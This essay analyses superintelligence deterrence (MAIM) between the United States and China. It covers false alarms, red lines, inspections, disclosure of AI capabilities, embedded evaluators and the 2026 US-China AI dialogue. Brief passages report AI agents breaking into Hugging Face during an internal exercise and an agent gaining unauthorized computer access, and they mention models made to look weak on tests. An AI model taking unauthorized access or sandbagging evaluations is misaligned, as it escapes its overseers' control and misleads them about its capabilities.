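Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, describes two errors that a state could make. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. If the United States then sabotaged the project, China might retaliate. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and China would reach superintelligence first.

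As with a suspected weapons programme, the evidence a state needs before it attacks depends on how much it would lose by attacking and how much loss the attack would prevent. Suppose one project in ten is a real bid for dominance, and sabotage would stop a rival's project but provoke retaliation that causes the attacker a loss of 20. Spies find a warning sign in 80 percent of real bids, but also in some harmless projects. The table shows when the state would use sabotage, depending on the false-alarm rate and on how much it would lose if a real bid succeeded.

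| Loss if a real bid succeeds | Chance of a real bid needed to justify sabotage | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 20% | False-alarm rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | After a sign | Never | Never |
| 100 | 20% | After a sign | After a sign | Never |
| 200 | 10% | After a sign | After a sign | After a sign |
| 1,000 | 2% | Always | Always | Always |

Poor evidence can lead a state either to miss real bids or to attack harmless projects, depending on how much it would lose if a rival succeeded. A warning sign raises the estimated chance of a real bid from 10 percent to 64 percent at the lowest false-alarm rate, 31 percent at the middle rate and 15 percent at the highest. If a rival's success would mean a loss of only 40, a state with poor evidence never acts and so misses every real bid. If the loss would be 200, the state acts on every sign, and at the highest false-alarm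 rate 85 percent of its attacks hit harmless projects.

In the last row, the state attacks every project whatever the quality of the evidence, although nine in ten are harmless. Spies miss a fifth of real bids, so even when they find nothing, the chance of a real bid stays above 2 percent, which is enough for the state to attack. To hold back, it would need evidence that rarely misses a real bid. If the sign appeared in 95 percent of real bids and 5 percent of harmless projects, finding no sign would lower the chance to 0.6 percent, and the state would wait.

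The loss in the first column is also an estimate, so a state can judge a rival's progress correctly and still attack because it overestimates what superintelligence could do.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state gains less by holding back if its rival may attack it anyway. Suppose a bid for dominance is worth 30 to a state, not counting losses from sabotage. Sabotage would mean a loss of 60, and the rival carries it out whenever it sees signs of a bid. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, making the bid raises the chance of sabotage from 5 to 80 percent. This adds an expected loss of 45, so the state holds back. With a false-alarm rate of 50 percent, the chance rises only from 50 to 80 percent. The added expected loss is then 18, so the state goes ahead.

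### Whether a rival would notice in time

Arnold doubts that the United States and China can observe each other well enough for MAIM to work. Governments can track chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Spies would have to watch many labs, including at least a dozen in the United States, and a breakthrough might happen too quickly for them to confirm it. Spying could also increase tensions, because a spy who measures a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

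He also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress. This reverses the incentive in Fearon's account of bargaining, because a state that fears sabotage wants to look weak. Its rival may therefore disbelieve a truthful claim that a project is harmless. If each side expects the other to attack, each has a reason to attack first, even if neither is close to superintelligence.

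Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without MAIM. They say intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway. MAIM would add agreed escalation steps, continuing talks and some inspection, giving states options between doing nothing and launching a major attack.

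They also cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly concludes that China would probably notice an American advance on that timescale but might miss a sudden jump caused by a better algorithm. Such a jump would be surprising, since progress has been fairly steady.

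This reply establishes that rejecting MAIM wouldn't make a rival's projects easier to observe, but adopting MAIM could still raise the risk of a mistaken attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to shift until governments can easily justify sabotage, which would reduce the downside of attacking. If that downside fell from 20 to 10 in the example, the chance needed to justify sabotage would halve in every row. A state that stood to lose 100 would then act on even the worst evidence in the table. The longer timescale helps only if a rival can tell that the recursion has begun.

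### Where to draw the line

Deterrence usually depends on a red line, an act that a state has warned will provoke a response. MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three are that a state can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, that others can monitor the line, and that everyone can understand it. The rest concern whether the threat is credible and strong enough, and whether the other side responds to incentives.

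MIRI's governance team thinks MAIM has no line that meets these conditions. AI is taking over AI research gradually, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. A model that a company builds for ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model can do, and they often improve it considerably after training. If rivals wait until AI is doing all the research, they may have very little time left.

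The team also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, but a state that can't see whether its rival has crossed the line may need inspections before it can make a credible threat. It could instead threaten projects or assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but this would be closer to blackmail and more likely to lead to a wider conflict.

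Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, since a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help would clearly justify disruption. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Talks could make the line clearer over time, and if talks failed, mild sabotage could show a rival that it had gone too far.

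The comparison with the power grid only partly answers the objection. The United States may leave its response to a cyberattack unclear, but everyone would know if the power had gone out. With AI, a state may not know whether a rival has done what it was forbidden to do. That doubt leads to false alarms and missed warnings, whereas doubt about the response can make a rival cautious. Mild sabotage is also a poor warning if the target mistakes it for a technical fault.

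Another objection is that sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. If sabotage prevented only half the expected loss, the chance needed to justify it would double, from 20 to 40 percent for a state that stood to lose 100. States would then make fewer mistaken attacks, but a state seeking dominance would also have less to fear. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is still useful if it slows a rival or forces it to spend money on protection. This seems right if the aim is to gain a few years to negotiate, but a government that expects its project to let it rule the world may well accept a delay.

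MIRI's team would draw the line much earlier, for example at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily and wouldn't have to guess what a project was for. But drawing the line there would delay some of AI's benefits.

Mazarr doubts that there will be a decisive moment for rivals to prevent. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single advance would let one country dominate. If leaders agree with him, their situation is closer to the first row of the table, where a state needs strong evidence before it attacks. But he accepts that leaders' perceptions matter at least as much as reality. If they expect a sudden and decisive lead, he thinks MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

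Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they protect those projects so that an attack would achieve little. The promises are subject to a version of the commitment problem, and he concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough. Protection could remove much of the reason to attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see it as a drastic escalation. A state that is only defending its data centres may look as if it is preparing to seek dominance once it is safe from attack.

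### The uncertain years before general AI

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains opposing views on whether a long period of uncertainty or a fast race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how capable their rivals are. They could count missiles, but much AI progress is hidden in private code and data, so they may assume the worst. She argues that a faster race could be safer if governments could observe one another's progress. Once AGI existed, it might also help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret their actions.

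Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. Companies used to hold back some models for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers typically had only days or weeks. The collection's editors add that competition might make states less willing to be transparent, which would undermine Kreps's case for speed.

A shorter race is safer only if speed doesn't raise the yearly risk too much. If the chance of a catastrophic miscalculation is 2 percent a year, the total chance over 20 years is 33 percent. A five-year race would be safer only if its yearly chance stayed below about 8 percent.

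Kreps's historical examples only partly support her argument. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba to deep uncertainty between the superpowers, but by the time of the Cuban crisis both sides knew that the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles.

In the same collection, Fearon argues that AGI wouldn't allow a state to safely disarm a nuclear power, because the attacker couldn't test its plan in real conditions and the defender could use decoys and other countermeasures. If he is right, a rival's lead would be much less dangerous than MAIM assumes. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so if they wrongly think a rival will soon be able to destroy their nuclear forces, they may attack to prevent it.

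*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) distinguishes three dangers of racing: a rival may win, the race may lead to war, and people may lose control of AI altogether. On the risk of war, the paper argues that two states may judge the balance of power differently because AI is hard to count. A secret cyberattack could also create the mutual optimism that Blainey described, by weakening one side without its knowledge so that both go to war expecting to win.

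They are less sure whether states would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the rival's programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. However, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over Cuba, and either country might do so again if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly. Better evidence of a rival's progress could therefore make an attack more likely, as Bas and Coe found with nuclear programmes.

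Rendall and colleagues also point out that if a government underestimates how powerful AI could become, it has less reason to attack a rival's project but also less reason to make sure that its own AI stays under control.

### What players do in simulations

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play governments and technology companies in an AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that, in the game, governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. The game's developers found that the companies generally race each other, and that they emphasize safety to governments but often neglect it internally. A government that believed the companies would underestimate the risk of an accident.

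In the exercises that MIRI's essay describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both countries down. David Abecassis, who wrote the essay, had not yet seen sabotage or even physical attacks halt AI development in such a game, though he notes that the sample is small.

These games suggest that sabotage could become a routine part of the competition instead of a threat that prevents it. But players don't suffer the consequences of a war, and the results depend on what the designers assume about how well sabotage works. Neither account compares teams that judged their rivals correctly with teams that didn't, so the games don't show how often a wrong estimate would cause an attack.

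## Whether disclosure and inspection lower the risk

A government that fears a rival's hidden AI project could ask to see it instead of sabotaging it. In *Causes of War* (1999), Van Evera argues that states seldom fight when both sides know who would win and what the war would cost, so governments should disclose more and deceive less. Disclosure could remove false optimism by showing an attacker how strong its target is. It could also end a false alarm by showing that a feared weapons programme doesn't exist.

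His main evidence is that false hopes of victory have accompanied many wars, but he doesn't compare those wars with crises that ended peacefully. Some of his own examples also suggest that access to information isn't enough to correct misperceptions. Before the war of 1904, Russia's military attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan's army might need hundreds of years to acquire the moral foundations of even the weakest European army. Hitler continued to doubt that Britain would fight for Poland despite many British warnings.

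Van Evera also argues that states become more secretive when attacking first brings an advantage, because a state that shows its strength may provoke an attack. Governments are therefore least willing to disclose their forces when a rival's mistake about those forces would be most dangerous.

Spies can sometimes provide information that governments won't disclose. Jervis notes that the Soviet Union had high-level spies with good access to American thinking during and after the Second World War, and suggests that both countries may have gained if the spies convinced Moscow that American motives were defensive. This example concerns intentions more than strength. Spying also provides this reassurance only while the observed side doesn't know what its rival can read. Otherwise, the observed side could plant reassuring documents, and the rival would have no reason to believe them.

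Accurate information can also do harm. In the bargaining model, correcting only one side's belief can eliminate every settlement that both sides would accept. In 1961, American satellite images corrected the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles, but the build-up continued.

### Why inspectors can make a state less safe

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that arms control is rare partly because inspections that prove a state's compliance can also expose its weaknesses. Inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base, and may discover how weak the rest of the army is. The paper argues that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, can't be the whole explanation, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could let inspectors in.

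An agreement therefore needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather break the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

In an invented example, an agreement is worth 20 to the state that might arm. If that state cheats, it gains another 30 if undetected but loses the 20 if caught, so it will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 60 percent. The other state's spies would detect cheating 30 percent of the time on their own, so inspections must add 30 percentage points. The agreement is worth 15 more to that second state than attacking.

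If each extra 10 points of detection also reveals military information worth 3 to the inspecting state, the 30 points needed to deter cheating give it an advantage of 9, and the agreement holds. If each 10 points reveals information worth 6, the advantage is 18, and the inspecting state does better by attacking. Milder inspections that raised detection to 50 percent would give it an advantage of only 12, too little to make attacking worthwhile, but the other state would then cheat, so no level of inspection works in this second case.

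An agreement can survive if inspections reveal little beyond compliance, or if spies and satellites can detect cheating without inspections. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that broad arms limits would have required because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of the period limited only the construction of capital ships, the largest warships, which each country's spies could monitor.

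Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because it thought the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Another explanation is that he wanted to keep Iran and others uncertain about Iraq's weapons, and he may have had both motives. Whatever the reason, the inspections never convinced other governments that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes for good.

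Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics, and a government that doesn't want limits can always cite spying as its reason for refusing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks are hard to satisfy because states refuse the inspections that would reassure them.

### What different AI disclosures give away

The trade-off can be more severe with AI, because some disclosures would give a rival the capability itself. A spy can copy a model, whereas a foreign inspector who counts battleships doesn't acquire any. The table compares four kinds of disclosure.

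| Disclosure | False estimate it could correct | What it gives a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much computing power a country or company has | Little know-how, but a list of sites would help a saboteur |
| Evaluation results | What a tested model can do | A target to match and some knowledge of weaknesses |
| Internal deployment | How advanced unreleased models are and how much AI research they do | Clues about methods and early warning of a growing lead |
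| Model weights | Almost anything about what that model can do | The model itself |

A chip count can refute the claim that a country is secretly running a project far larger than its chips could support. It can't show what a developer uses the chips for or how efficiently, so a rival could still miss a breakthrough in methods. A national total also reveals less than a list of data centres. Even so, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names computing power and training as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish.

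Evaluation results are more direct evidence of what a model can do, and they reveal little about how to build it. But a developer can choose tests on which its model does well, or try to make the model look weak if it fears sabotage. The results will change a rival's estimate only if the rival trusts whoever ran the tests.

Information about how labs use their models internally would fill the largest gap in what outsiders know. Release dates understate the lead of American labs that hold back their best models, and disclosure would correct this. But it might also alarm Chinese leaders enough to consider sabotage, especially if they learned that an unreleased model was already doing much of a lab's research.

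Releasing a model's weights requires the least trust, because rivals can run the model and test it themselves. But they can also use it, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't undo the release. A developer that released the weights of its best model to prove it was ahead would give up much of its lead. It could instead let foreign testers question the model under supervision, which would show them much of what the model can do without giving them a copy. It would have to limit the number of questions to prevent distillation.

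Evaluation results and national chip counts therefore seem the best candidates for correcting a false estimate without giving up much capability. Disclosing either can still do harm in some cases. In the race models, developers that learn they are nearly level may take less care, even when the information is true.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Rivals could also show sensitive evidence to outsiders who publish only their conclusions. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that also calls for outside auditors or evaluators.

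Such access matters because a test of the finished model can come too late to catch problems that arise during development. In July, during an internal exercise, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Apollo Research (2026) argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that tests of a final version could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development.

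Anthropic has moved further towards fulfilling its pledge. It first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and in October it announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

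OpenAI also dismissed three employees that autumn, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva (2026) republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the case shows how easily a company's secrecy rules can conflict with the work of its evaluators.

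A foreign government could learn from an evaluator's report that an unreleased model is far more capable than any public one, even if the report omits how the company built it. The evaluators are also a risk, because a foreign intelligence service could recruit or hack anyone with an employee's access. Companies can reduce both dangers by removing details from reports and limiting access, but this makes the reports less informative.

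A rival must also believe what it reads. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A Chinese official might discount a reassuring report on those grounds alone, and might not trust an American non-profit either. The pledges also come from American companies, so they don't correct American estimates of Chinese labs. They are more likely to help at home, where the American government and rival American companies could learn from a credible report how far a developer has really got.

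### The dialogue between the United States and China

After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and China called them the AI Dialogue. Both said the talks would cover AI's risks and benefits and continue in November.

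The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Knowing how the other side tests its models would help each government interpret published results and see which dangers the other takes seriously. But it wouldn't reveal how capable any particular model was, and a developer might train a model to do well on the tests.

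Warning a rival about an AI incident could reveal a country's capabilities. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says a likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. A government that reported this would be admitting that one of its companies had a model capable of such a break-in and had lost control of it. Triolo thinks how long the planned US-China channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

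The main benefit of a reporting channel would be to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay by Xiao from Tsinghua University, considers this danger especially serious when trust is low. Suppose that 80 of 100 break-ins by AI agents are accidents and 20 are attacks. If governments report every accident and disguise only 5 of the attacks as accidents, about 6 percent of reported break-ins are attacks. If they disguise all 20, the figure is 20 percent, the same as for all break-ins, so a report doesn't help the victim judge whether a break-in was an attack. The channel therefore needs some way to check a claim, such as logs of what the agent did, but those logs may expose the company's methods.

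Progress since September has been modest. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

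Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should never take major military action autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. An unwritten promise with no inspections gives neither side much evidence about the other's weapons. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the American government moved that same week to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips.

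### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, argues that a leading country might benefit from sharing part of its lead. Its model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead with China.

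In the proposed exchange, the laggard stops its research towards transformative AI. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets useful technology that the leader has already tested, and the leader is sure to finish first. Both face fewer accidents because only one is trying out new systems. If either breaks the deal, they return to racing.

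Paying the laggard to stay out of the race would be less reliable than sharing knowledge with it. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, and the laggard would foresee this. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again.

Whether the deal holds depends on the size of the gap and the value of ordinary advances in AI. If such advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up even without a deal. If they are worth too much, the deal fails whatever the gap. For values in between, the deal may hold only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager measure the gap in discoveries and give an example in which the deal holds only when the gap is two.

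| Gap in discoveries | Would the leader keep the deal? | Would the laggard keep the deal? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 or more | No | Yes | Race |

The laggard won't give up at a gap of one because its chance of winning is too good, and the leader won't share at a gap of three or more because it is too confident of winning. Higher stakes can make a deal easier because the leader has more reason to remove even a small chance of losing.

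These numbers don't translate into months or benchmark scores, and Stafford and Trager leave open how states would measure a discovery. They find that a deal can survive imperfect monitoring. A little cheating by the laggard need not ruin it, and large-scale cheating would probably require hiring and purchases that the leader could see. The harder problem is that the laggard must let its rival reach the most powerful technology first. A government that expected the winner to dominate it might consider older discoveries poor compensation.

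In the basic model both states know the gap, but the example can also show what happens if one misjudges it. When the true gap is two, a laggard that underestimates the leader and thinks the gap is one will race. A leader that underestimates the laggard and thinks the gap is three will stop sharing. Overestimates can have the opposite effect. When the true gap is three, a leader that overestimates the laggard and thinks the gap is two will keep sharing, and the laggard will accept. When the true gap is one, a laggard that thinks it is two will hold back. In the last two cases, an inspection that revealed the true gap would restart the race.
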